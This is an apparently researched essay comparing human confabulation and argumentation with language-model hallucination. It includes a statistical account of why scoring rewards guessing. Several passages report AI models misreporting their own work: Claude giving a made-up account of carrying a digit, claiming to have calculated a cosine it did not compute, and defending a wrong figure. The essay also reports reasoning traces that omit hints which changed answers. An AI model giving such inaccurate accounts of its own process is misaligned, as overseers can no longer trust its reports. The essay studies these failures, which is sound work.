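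The researchers tested whether the right argument had persuaded people merely by sounding clever. They changed the question to whether a married person was looking at another married person, which can't be determined, and showed people the same two arguments. Only 1 of 26 people who had answered correctly was persuaded by the argument that no longer worked.

The researchers then had 98 Swiss students try the problem about Linda alone and again in live discussion groups of three to five. After some exclusions, the share with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%. In 11 groups, at least one member had solved the problem alone. All 11 adopted the right answer, although in four of them the most confident member had not solved it. In five groups, a lone solver persuaded the other members, who had all agreed on the wrong answer. Another three groups found the right answer although none of their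 members had solved the problem alone.

The researchers left out one group that contained a solver but rejected the solver's answer, on the ground that widowers and people in civil unions may count as neither married nor unmarried. The exclusion is reasonable, since the group had understood the logic and was quibbling about the wording, but the record would not have been perfect with that group included.

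In the last experiment, 151 French schoolchildren aged about ten solved arithmetic problems alone and in groups. On two of the problems, a child with the right answer prevailed in 14 of the 15 groups that had one. On the third, children with the right answer prevailed in only 8 of 13 groups. In that problem, a collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. The profit is €20, but many people say €10, because buying the stamp back at a higher price feels like losing the first gain. Trouche and colleagues suggest that children who had calculated correctly couldn't explain what was wrong with that feeling, so a confident classmate with the wrong answer could prevail.

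Confidence mattered more in earlier experiments. Paul Zarnoth and Janet Sniezek had pairs of people solve easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident member was right adopted that member's answer, but so did 7 of the 12 pairs whose more confident member was wrong. Nicholas Aramovich and James Larson found that people who were the only ones in their group with the right answer sometimes kept quiet because they were unsure of it. Some of these people may have guessed from a list of options and had no argument to offer, so Trouche's team counted an answer as right only if the participant had evidently understood the problem. The team also chose problems on which arguments were most likely to matter. Their results therefore show that people can follow a good argument even when a confident speaker disagrees with it, but not how often they do so in ordinary life.

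### Meeting one's own argument as a stranger's

None of these experiments compares how people judge their own reasons with how they judge someone else's. Other people's arguments may be better or worse than one's own, so a fair comparison has to use the same argument in both cases. *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) used a trick to do this.

Participants first solved five short logic problems and wrote down a reason for each answer. In a problem of this type, a person might be told that a shop sells apples and that none of them are organic, and then have to work out what follows about the shop's fruit. The correct answer is that some of the fruit is not organic, though it is tempting to say that none of the fruit is organic.

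In the next phase, participants saw the same problems again. Each time, the screen reminded them of their own answer and showed a different answer with an argument for it, supposedly from another participant. They could keep their answer or change it. On the fourth problem, the researchers told participants they had given a different answer from their real one, and presented their real answer and argument as another person's. Afterwards, the researchers explained the switch and asked participants whether they had noticed it.

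In a second experiment, participants also gave a quick intuitive answer before giving any reasons, so the researchers could see whether producing a reason led people to correct themselves.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who took part | 237 | 174 |
| Missed the switch | 47% | 54% |
| Of these, rejected their own argument | 56% | 58% |
| Rejected it when it supported an invalid answer | 66% | 69% |
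| Rejected it when it supported the valid answer | 41% | 43% |

Giving reasons made almost no difference to participants' answers. In the second experiment, they averaged 2.9 correct out of five when answering quickly and 2.9 again after writing justifications. On the problem that the researchers later switched, 141 of 164 people kept their first answer, and participants abandoned valid answers about as often as invalid ones. A few minutes later, more than half of those who missed the switch rejected the argument they had just written, and they rejected bad arguments more often than good ones.

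This is the most direct evidence for selective laziness, but it has a serious gap because the analysis leaves out the participants who noticed the switch, about half of the total. In the first experiment, 64% of those who had answered the problem correctly noticed, compared with 41% of those who had answered wrongly. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* suggests a sceptical reading, that the remaining participants were not paying much attention to the problems or their own answers. Careful people may therefore be less lazy about their own reasons than the results imply.

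Inattention alone would not explain why people rejected invalid arguments more often than valid ones. But this compares different people. Those who wrote valid arguments had already solved the problem once and may have been better at solving it again. Those who wrote invalid ones were then shown the valid answer as their own, so they could be right just by keeping it.

The switch also changed two things at once, because participants believed both that the argument was someone else's and that they themselves held a different view. Trouche and colleagues recognise that people examine an argument more thoroughly when they disagree with its conclusion, and they chose this combination because it occurs in real disputes. But the experiment can't show whether people would be just as strict with a stranger who agreed with them. Earlier research on logic problems suggests that they would not. If so,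 a listener is useful mostly because they disagree. The same question arises when researchers show a language model its own error as if a user had made it.

No direct replication of the experiment appears to have been published. The result comes from 194 people who missed the switch in two online experiments by one team. In each experiment, the difference between valid and invalid arguments was statistically significant, though not by a wide margin.

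### Where groups do badly

Early research on groups was mostly discouraging. Mercier notes that members often put in less effort than they would alone, and that groups sometimes polarised, ending up with a more extreme view than their members had held before. In a later chapter on collaborative reasoning, Moshman agrees that groups can be less rational than their members.

Groups can also fail to use what they know. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus asked small groups to choose between imaginary candidates for a student office. Each member read only part of the information, and that part made the best candidate look worse than a rival. Together the members had enough information to identify the best candidate. But they mostly discussed facts they all already knew and facts that supported the candidate they preferred, so the groups tended to choose the candidate most members had favoured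 at the start. Myside bias probably makes this failure worse.

A checkable answer doesn't guarantee that a group will succeed either. Massolo and colleagues asked 239 students in Argentina to judge whether conclusions followed from their premises. Groups did better than individuals on valid arguments (81% right against 68%) but not on invalid ones (70% against 74%). Groups did worst on invalid arguments with believable conclusions, averaging 0.99 right out of two, against 1.22 for individuals. One such argument was that no writer is an actress and some famous women are actresses, so some writers are not famous women. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because the premises would still hold if every writer were a famous woman who didn't act.

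The researchers suggest that when everybody believes the conclusion, everybody looks for a way to make the argument work. The argumentative theory would predict this for a group that agrees from the start. However, the statistical evidence is weaker than it looks, because the analysis counts each of the 120 group members as a separate case even though each group gave one joint answer.

*Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types* (Massolo and Traversi, 2025) compared such factual arguments with arguments about abortion. The factual part seems to use the same 115 students as a second study in the 2024 paper, so it is not a separate confirmation. Every group that answered a factual problem correctly had at least one member who had solved it when working alone. But when exactly one member had done so, the group answered correctly only 27% of the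 time. Some of those members had probably guessed, since there were only two possible answers.

On arguments about abortion, 111 other students scored 77% in groups and 67% alone, but the groups tended to follow their majority. They also became worse at rejecting invalid arguments for conclusions their members opposed, with scores falling from 77% to 65%. Premise 2 implies that people should be especially good at finding the flaws in such arguments. The sample is a poor test of how groups handle disagreement, though, because 92% of the students supported abortion and two thirds of the groups included no one who opposed it.

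*Thinking together* (Carbone, Marcatto and Ferrante, 2026) found that discussion helped people judge false news stories, aIthough logic alone can't settle whether a news story is true. In groups of three, 111 Italian students rated two true stories and two false ones, then rated each again after a six-minute discussion or after writing down their own reasons. Accuracy on the false stories rose from 3.84 to 4.35 on a six-point scale after discussion. After solitary writing it rose from 3.88 to 4.08, a difference that could easily be chance.

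Students usually improved when their partners had started out more accurate than them. Only 16 of the 44 students whose partners had started out less accurate got worse, so students were not simply moving towards the average. In four groups, all 12 students believed the false story at first, and 5 of them judged it false after talking.

Discussion did not help people judge the true stories, whose ratings fell slightly. Some of the gain on false stories may therefore come from greater suspicion of any story, since a weak argument can raise a doubt that only good evidence can remove. The result is promising but needs repeating, because the experiment used only four stories and the difference between discussion and writing was narrowly significant. The asymmetry is still relevant to the social account, because a critic who makes people doubt false claims may also make them doubt true ones.

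### People who reason well alone

Some people solve even the Wason task without help, and training can make solitary reasoners much better at testing their own ideas. Another of Wason's puzzles, the rule discovery task, shows this. The experimenter says that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a rule, and participants test other sets of three to discover it. Most suspect something like "even numbers going up by two" and test only examples that fit. The actual rule is only that the numbers increase, so they keep hearing "yes" and become surer of a wrong answer.

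*Training People to Think in Opposites Facilitates the Falsification Process* reports an experiment in which participants working alone learned to consider the opposite of what they had noticed. About 57% then guessed the rule correctly at their first attempt. The experiment did not compare them with groups, and a similar prompt in an earlier study, which used a different task, helped small groups but not individuals. Still, the result is evidence that a person can do some of a critic's work alone, as Mercier and Sperber accept.

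Time to think can also help. Carbone and colleagues cite an experiment by Bence Bago and others in which people first judged headlines quickly and then had a chance to reconsider. They believed false headlines less after reconsidering, but ended up no more accurate than people who had never been hurried. The Italian students had judged their stories without time pressure from the start, which may be why writing about them alone added so little. Thinking alone seems to help people correct hasty answers much more than it helps them improve considered ones.

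### When discussion helps

Discussion helps most when listeners can check the answer. According to a 1986 account by the psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis, this requires that the members who can't solve a problem know enough to recognise a correct solution, and that the member who can solve it has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. The Wason task meets these requirements for most adults. A physics problem that Iris Levin and Sara Druyan gave to schoolchildren did not, because it depended on the difference between ordinary speed and speed of rotation, which the children hadn't learned. The children who were wrong often convinced those who were right, possibly with quite sensible arguments.

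Discussion also needs disagreement, as Mercier and Sperber's theory implies. Disagreement usually arises because members start with different answers, but the three Swiss groups that began unanimously wrong still ended right. In such cases a member has to start doubting the shared answer during the conversation, and the Argentine results on believable conclusions suggest that this often doesn't happen.

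The theory also requires people to share an interest in being right, but they can do so without goodwill. The rivals in the auctions each stood to earn money from a correct answer, and they learned as much as cooperating groups did.

Many questions that people ask a chatbot don't meet the requirement that listeners can check the answer. The psychologist Asher Koriat found that, for questions of perception and general knowledge, weighting each member's answer by that member's confidence is enough to reproduce the outcome of a group discussion. The date of a stranger's birthday is general knowledge of this kind, because no argument can show that an answer is right.

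## Confabulation in people and in language models

Confabulation includes both false memories in people with brain damage and invented reasons in healthy people, and psychologists have mostly studied the two separately. The social account is a theory about giving reasons, so it can explain invented reasons much more easily than false memories.

### False memories after brain damage

*A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* (Dalla Barba and La Corte, 2015) uses the case of a patient known as CA to show that a listener who doesn't know the patient can't tell a confabulation from a memory. CA was 67 and had Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder that usually follows heavy drinking and a lack of vitamin B1. When a doctor asked how her illness began, she described a sore throat so bad that she couldn't go to school, and said her mother had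 called the doctor. Another patient, MG, told a radiologist that he had brought a friend to the hospital, and that the friend's neurologist had noticed MG's own problems and sent him for a scan. The radiologist suspected nothing, although the friend did not exist.

In the studies that Dalla Barba and La Corte draw on, fewer than 5% of confabulations were bizarre or fantastic. Patients mostly reported a habit or a repeated event as if it had happened on a particular occasion. The researchers think these patients can no longer distinguish a unique event from something that often happens, so when asked about yesterday, they describe a typical day. The same confusion affects the present and the future. A patient called MB tried to leave his hospital room to buy clothes because he believed a taxi was waiting downstairs.

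People seem to need a partly working memory system to confabulate. One review of 79 confabulating patients found none with damage to the hippocampus, a brain structure essential for remembering events. Patients who have lost it completely on both sides have severe amnesia but don't confabulate. Dalla Barba and La Corte conclude that the hippocampus produces the false memories when damage elsewhere in the brain disrupts its function.

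Other researchers think that patients confabulate to fill a gap, or to avoid the embarrassment of having no answer, which would be a social cause. According to *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, this explanation seems to account for some passing confabulations but not for the ones that patients act on. MB's attempt to catch his taxi is hard to explain as a way to avoid embarrassment.

Patients also defend their false memories. Bortolotti (2018), in *Stranger than Fiction*, describes Henry, who had memory problems after damage to the front of his brain. He said he had been married for four months, when he had been married for 30 years. Asked how he could already have four children, he said they were adopted, which was also false. Bortolotti calls the first false claim a primary confabulation and the one that defends it a secondary confabulation. *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* describes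 a 77-year-old woman who recounted journeys she had never made. When doctors questioned her, she gave plausible explanations even for the lack of photographs.

### Invented reasons in healthy people

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. In one study, 52 passers-by in a shop examined four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when giving a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

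In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which were meant to influence a later task. For example, the pair "ocean-moon" was meant to make them think of Tide when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of intended answers rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it.

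Nisbett and Wilson think people get such explanations from common-sense theories about what usually causes what. They tested this by giving 152 students a harrowing scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*. Leaving out a description of a baby's filthy crib made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene. But 86% of those who read the description said it had made the scene more moving, and students who read the scene without it predicted that it would. Students explaining their own reactions thus did no better than students guessing how the description would affect them. On this view, self-explanations are right only when the common-sense theory behind them happens to be right.

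Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They also accept that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that the reasons people gave may sometimes have mattered more than the influence being studied. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking study are wrong about what introspection is supposed to reveal. A shopper may know that one pair seemed better, but have no way of knowing that its position made it seem so.

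A later experiment is more convincing because people gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005, *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the participant had chosen it. Johansson later co-wrote the study of selective laziness, which used the same kind of trick with arguments instead of faces.

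Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps immediately, and at most 26% when the researchers included suspicions reported afterwards. Independent raters found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion between explanations of real choices and explanations of swapped ones. Some people cited features that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile when the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn. The experiment shows that people can invent reasons without noticing, but it doesn't show that they invent all their reasons.

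The effect, which the researchers call choice blindness, also occurs with taste and smell. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) had people choose between two jams or two teas and then secretly switched the two. People detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

Studies of split-brain patients come closest to showing an invented reason as it forms. Surgeons had cut the main bundle of nerve fibres connecting the two halves of these patients' brains to treat severe epilepsy. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient known as P.S. two pictures at once, so that his left hemisphere saw a chicken's claw and his right hemisphere saw a snowy scene. He then pointed to related pictures, choosing a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his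 left. His left hemisphere, which produces speech in most people, had not seen the snow. When asked about his choices, P.S. said that the claw went with the chicken and that one needs a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. He is only one patient, with a far from typical brain, but the experimenters knew he had picked the shovel because they had shown his right hemisphere the snow.

### What the argumentative theory can explain

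In all these experiments, somebody asks for a reason. According to Mercier and Sperber's theory, people justify themselves to protect their standing with others. To do this they need a reason the listener will accept, and a plausible one works as well as a true one. A speaker who shares the listener's common-sense theories can find such a reason without knowing the real cause. The theory therefore predicts answers like those of the students who explained their choice of Tide by its fame.

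In *Confabulation and conversation* (2017), Max Coltheart instead attributes confabulation to a "drive for causal understanding" that patients and healthy people share. Brain damage gives patients abnormal experiences, which they explain as anyone would explain an odd event. On his view, P.S. would have wanted to know why his hand had chosen a shovel even if nobody had asked. Others think that clinical confabulations are stories that give events a social meaning, and Stammers (2018) tries to reconcile the two positions in *Confabulation, Explanation, and the Pursuit of Resonant Meaning*. The experiments described above don't show whether Coltheart or Mercier and Sperber are right, because an experimenter always asked for the explanation. A better test would compare what people tell others about their choices with what they come to believe when they expect never to discuss them.

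Neither justification nor argument explains CA's remark about a sore throat, because she was not defending a decision or trying to persuade anyone. The argumentative theory describes how people support claims they already hold, so it explains little about where false memories come from. It explains why Henry, after somebody pointed out the problem, said his children were adopted, but not why he thought he had been married for four months.

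### The birthday and the sum

The three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai look like primary confabulations. The Confabulation Battery, a questionnaire neurologists use with patients, includes questions that healthy people answer with "I don't know", such as what they did on an ordinary date many years ago. *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* reports on a patient, C, who confabulated unusually often when asked such questions about events in his life. Asking a model for a stranger's birthday similarly tests whether it will say "I don't know" when it lacks the information.

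The likeness is limited because patients mostly invent things about their own lives, whereas a model has no personal past and mostly invents facts about the world. Dalla Barba and La Corte note that confabulating patients usually keep their general knowledge, and that patients with no memory of past events can often still give their own date of birth.

de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, consider "confabulation" a better term than "hallucination" for chatbot errors, but they place the similarity in behaviour and not in mechanism. Both the patient and the model fill a gap with something that fits its surroundings. A patient may replace a missing episode with a general pattern of how life goes, and a model may replace a missing fact with words that often occur in such a sentence. The researchers exclude errors that a model learned from false text,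 since there it has no gap to fill and is simply misinformed. They also point out that healthy people and models can fall for the same trick question. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, both may answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's.

Claude's explanation that it carried the 1 when it added 36 and 59 is an invented reason. Nisbett and Wilson's students did something similar when they explained their reactions by citing what would normally cause such reactions. Claude's defence of its figure in the exchange about the bottle of water has its closest human parallel in Henry's claim that his children were adopted.

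Most of the familiar examples of hallucination are false statements of fact, such as wrong dates and references to articles that don't exist. They resemble false memories much more than invented reasons, which is a problem for the social account. If Dalla Barba and La Corte are right that patients report what usually happens instead of what happened on a particular occasion, then even false memories, the human parallel for invented facts, can be explained without a listener or a dispute.

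### When a model's explanation differs from its computation

Anthropic's researchers found another mismatch besides Claude's description of its arithmetic, which could have been an isolated failure, since people also add without noticing every step. When they asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, which it could not easily calculate, it sometimes gave an answer and claimed to have calculated it. They found no evidence inside the model that it had done so. This evidence is more direct than the evidence about Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, because the researchers could examine the process that produced the answer. However, their method captures only part of a model's computation, even for short prompts, so they could have missed a calculation.

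Reasoning traces allow a different test. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the options. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the trace mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the omissions were not simply due to short traces.

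The design is close to that of the stocking study. In both, the researchers introduce an influence, confirm that it changed the choice, and check whether the explanation mentions it. But leaving out an influence is a lesser fault than inventing a reason. A trace can omit the hint and still contain steps that helped to produce the answer, whereas P.S. made his remark about the chicken shed after he had chosen. Newer models have replaced both of those tested, so the percentages may not apply to current systems. The experiment does show that a long, orderly trace can leave out something that decided the answer.

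Models can also misidentify why their actions work. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had models choose settings for two kinds of software and explain their choices. When the models tried to improve a compiler's output, they could see little of what was happening inside the machine, and their rate of successful actions was 31 percentage points higher than their rate of correct explanations. When they adjusted the settings used to train a machine-learning system, they could observe more, and their rate of correct explanations was 30 points higher than their rate of successful actions. The explanations were coherent in both tasks, so a reader could not have used coherence to tell which ones were correct.

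The gap between the two tasks was 61 points, with a wide 95% confidence interval of about 33 to 91. The experiment also concerns explanations of outside systems, not of the model's own computation. It is still relevant because Chacón Sartori suggests a reason for the coherence. He borrows the philosopher Peter Lipton's distinction between a "lovely" explanation, which is simple and satisfying, and a "likely" one, which is probably true, and argues that developers train models to produce text that people find compelling. If so, training on approval could teach a model to offer whatever reason an audience will accept, a habit Mercier and Sperber ascribe to people. The experiment did not vary the training, so it can't confirm this.

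### What to call the errors

The common names for these errors imply different causes. "Hallucination" suggests that a model misperceives something. In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), which PsyPost quotes at length, Michael Townsen Hicks and colleagues object that the word makes people think the machine is trying to convey something it believes. De Boer and colleagues find the term more suitable for speech-to-text software. This software sometimes writes down words that nobody spoke, especially when the recording is silent or unclear, which resembles hearing a voice that isn't there.

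"Confabulation" suggests that the model fills a gap without meaning to deceive, which describes the invented birthday well. The term's weakness is that it implies sincerity. People who confabulate believe what they say, and it is unclear what it would mean for a model to believe something. The internal difference Anthropic found between known and invented answers doesn't settle the question, since Scott Slotnick and Daniel Schacter reported in 2004 that parts of the brain that process vision respond differently to true and false memories, even when people believe both.

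Hicks and colleagues prefer the term "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. Unlike a liar, who tries to hide the truth, a bullshitter cares only about what a statement achieves, not whether it is true. On this view, ChatGPT's false statements come from indifference to the truth. Hicks's group distinguishes hard bullshit, which requires an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is doing, from soft bullshit, which does not. They conclude that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* also recommends the word.

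Indifference describes pretraining well, because pretraining rewards a model for matching its training text whether that text is true or false. It also fits the invented cosine, which Anthropic's researchers compared to bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense. But it is a poor description of Claude's refusal to answer the question about Michael Batkin. The model's output depended on whether it recognised the name, and a speaker who says "I don't know" for lack of information is not indifferent to the truth.

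The Astral Codex Ten essay's phrase "shameless guesses" implies that incentives are the cause. It fits the three different birthdays DeepSeek gave better than any of the other terms. It fits Claude's account of how it did its sum less well, because the school method is a standard explanation rather than a guess at an unknown fact.

Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, want to drop mental metaphors for chatbot errors. They rely on George Lakoff and Mark Johnson's theory that a metaphor helps people understand an unfamiliar subject by matching it with a familiar one. A metaphor fails if the two subjects are too different, if it is unclear which of their features correspond, or if the supposedly familiar subject is poorly understood. Pantsar and Fabry think the mental terms fail in one or more of these ways. Hallucination is a conscious perceptual experience,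 but a chatbot has no such experiences, and producing language is an action, not a perception. Researchers disagree about what confabulation is. It may be a false memory of a personal event or an attempt to make sense of one's own life, but a chatbot has no personal events to misremember and makes no such attempt. Even soft bullshit implies that the speaker has an agenda. As for hard bullshit, describing a chatbot as intending something doesn't show that it does, and what its developers intended is a separate question.

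Pantsar and Fabry also reject the reply that these terms are only words, because many people may take them literally. Someone who believes that a chatbot has beliefs and feelings may trust its emotional advice too much. They recommend plain terms such as "factually incorrect" and ask what anyone would lose by using them.

One answer is that "incorrect" does not distinguish between errors that need different fixes. It covers a falsehood the model learned from a bad source, a birthday that changes each time the model is asked, and a false report of how the model did a sum. Better training text might fix the first error but would not fix the last. A more specific word is useful if it groups errors that have something in common and suggests how to test for them.

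"Confabulation" meets that standard when it refers to invented reasons, and the comparison doesn't depend on consciousness. Nisbett and Wilson identified mistaken explanations by changing an influence, measuring its effect and comparing that effect with what people reported. Chen's group followed the same steps with a model. This supplies the correspondence that Pantsar and Fabry say is missing, at least for this use of the word. The comparison also suggests further tests, such as whether a model explains its own answers better than a second model that sees only the question and the answer.

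Their objection is harder to answer for invented facts. People who confabulate and language models both fill gaps, but "unsupported guess" describes this just as well without implying amnesia, sincerity or a remembered life. Readers may also take a mental word literally, however it is defined. Experiments would be needed to show how often they do. Pantsar and Fabry's evidence that people readily treat machines as human doesn't show how much these particular words contribute.

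## The statistical explanation of hallucination

The statistical account explains unsupported guesses without referring to a listener. Kalai and colleagues set it out in a 2025 preprint and revised it for *Nature* in 2026. They argue that pretraining leads a model to make false statements even if its training text contains none, and that marking answers only as right or wrong then favours models that guess.

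### Why writing is harder than recognising

The argument begins by comparing writing with an easier task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. To write only valid statements, a model would have to avoid all the invalid ones it could write instead. If it can't tell the two apart, it will write some invalid ones.

To make this exact, Kalai and colleagues take a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts, V, and errors, E. An admission of ignorance counts as valid, and the training text contains no errors. They then imagine a test in which half the statements come from the same source as the training text and half are errors picked at random. A model can take this test without further training, because it already gives every statement a probability. It counts as accepting a statement if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They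 prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model writes an error. The misclassification rate is the share of test statements that it wrongly accepts or rejects. The ratio |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, which is tiny when there are many ways to be wrong. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration by comparing how often the model writes statements from the group it accepts with how often the source of the training text produces them.

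The factor of two arises because each kind of statement makes up only half the test. If the model accepts an error, it gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, while the test gives it only half of 1/|E|. The model therefore writes the error at least twice as often as the test presents it.

Wrongly rejected statements need a different argument. If they make up 15% of the test, and therefore 30% of the source text, a calibrated model will also draw about 30% of its output from statements it rejects. Valid statements can account for very little of that 30%, because there are few of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so almost all of it must be errors.

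### The birthday case in numbers

In one example, the model has never seen a person's birthday, and the source text always gives a date when it mentions that birthday. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". The model can do no better than give each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one. Right dates make up half the test, so the misclassification rate is 50%. Because the model accepts nothing, δ is zero. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 2/364, or 99.5%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

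Kalai and colleagues use a method devised by Alan Turing to estimate how often a model will face a birthday that was missing from its training text. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species she has seen only once, the chance that her next sighting will be of a new species is about 20%. In the same way, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthdays appear only once, about 20% of further statements from the same source would concern people whose birthdays are missing from the text. A base model, meaning one that has had only pretraining, should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong if it is calibrated. The model may remember the birthdays that appear once, but the method uses their number to estimate how many are missing.

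The share of training statements whose subject appears exactly once is the singleton rate. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the number of wrong answers to each question, and N is the number of training statements. With a singleton rate of 20%, perfect calibration and 100 million statements, the floor is about 18%. With one million, the allowance for chance is much larger and the floor falls below 8%. Kalai and colleagues also show that some calibrated model can hallucinate at close to the singleton rate, so nobody could prove a much higher floor for calibrated models in general. For capitals of countries, which training text repeats many times, the singleton rate is close to zero, so the formula sets no useful floor.

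Adding admissions of ignorance to the training text doesn't remove the floor. A model learns from such text how often writers said they didn't know something, but their ignorance is unrelated to which birthdays are missing from the model's training.

### What the bound assumes

The proof about birthdays assumes that the facts are random and unrelated, so nothing else in the text gives a clue to them. It also assumes that each fact can be written in only one way, that the training text has no errors, and that questions resemble those in training. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where the last three assumptions fail.

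The argument depends most on the assumption that the model is calibrated. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but it predicts text very badly. Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration because a model that gave too much or too little total probability to the statements it favours could predict better by rescaling those probabilities. Post-training has other goals. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it.

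Kalai and colleagues say that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, claim that the transformer, the design behind most language models, cannot abstain because it must always add another token. But "I don't know" is also a string of tokens, and chatbots can produce it.

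*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) points out that, if the bound is right, one can estimate how often a well-calibrated model hallucinates from simple counts of its training data. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship with very simple models that choose each item in a record based only on the item before it. They trained these models on 10,000 film records, each listing two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts seen once (the singleton rate) rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records the models produced rose from about 0% to about 50%. The share of false records stayed below the singleton rate partly because calibration also worsened, and the bound subtracts miscalibration.

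They also made calibration worse on purpose. Repeating 5% of the training examples ten times late in the training of T5-Small, a language model, cut its hallucinations by about 40%. In two versions of GPT-2, repeating examples late increased hallucination, while repeating them early reduced it by 8% to 10%. These models are tiny by current standards, and the facts were in a fixed format or came from invented biographies. Still, the researchers changed the hallucination rate by changing only how often facts appeared, as the statistical account predicts.

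In this account, errors can arise because a model is badly suited to a task, as well as because facts are rare. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", and Kalai and colleagues suggest this was because it receives the word as four tokens rather than as letters. The company's reasoning model, R1, spelled the word out in its trace and counted correctly.

The singleton argument doesn't explain why models invent references to books and articles, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Publications usually appear in many places, such as journal websites and authors' CVs, so their singleton rate should be low, yet models have often made them up. Kalai and colleagues say this could be because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does, which is plausible.

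### Why guessing pays

Post-training reduces hallucination and could teach a model to abstain whenever it lacks a fact, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring tests discourages abstaining. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while abstaining scores nothing. Guessing therefore scores better on average than abstaining if the guess has any chance of being right.

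Results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show how this affects rankings. Kalai and colleagues report that OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of them correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and left the rest unanswered. By accuracy, o4-mini ranks higher, though it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer lost a point, o4-mini would score −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini −5. GPT-5-mini could also have got some of the skipped questions right. When the researchers told both models that only correct answers counted, GPT-5-mini answered nearly every question and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

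"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten influential tests and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for admitting ignorance. Even WildBench's marking guide could score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. The paper argues that separate tests for hallucination won't help much if developers choose between models by their scores on the main tests.

The proposed remedy is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. The examiner picks a confidence threshold, t, and tells the model that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t). This is above zero only when p is greater than t, so the model does best by answering when its confidence exceeds the threshold and abstaining otherwise.

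| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score for answering at 60% confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

At a threshold of 0.75, for example, the average is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6. (The 2025 preprint gives the cost in this case as 2, which is a slip.)

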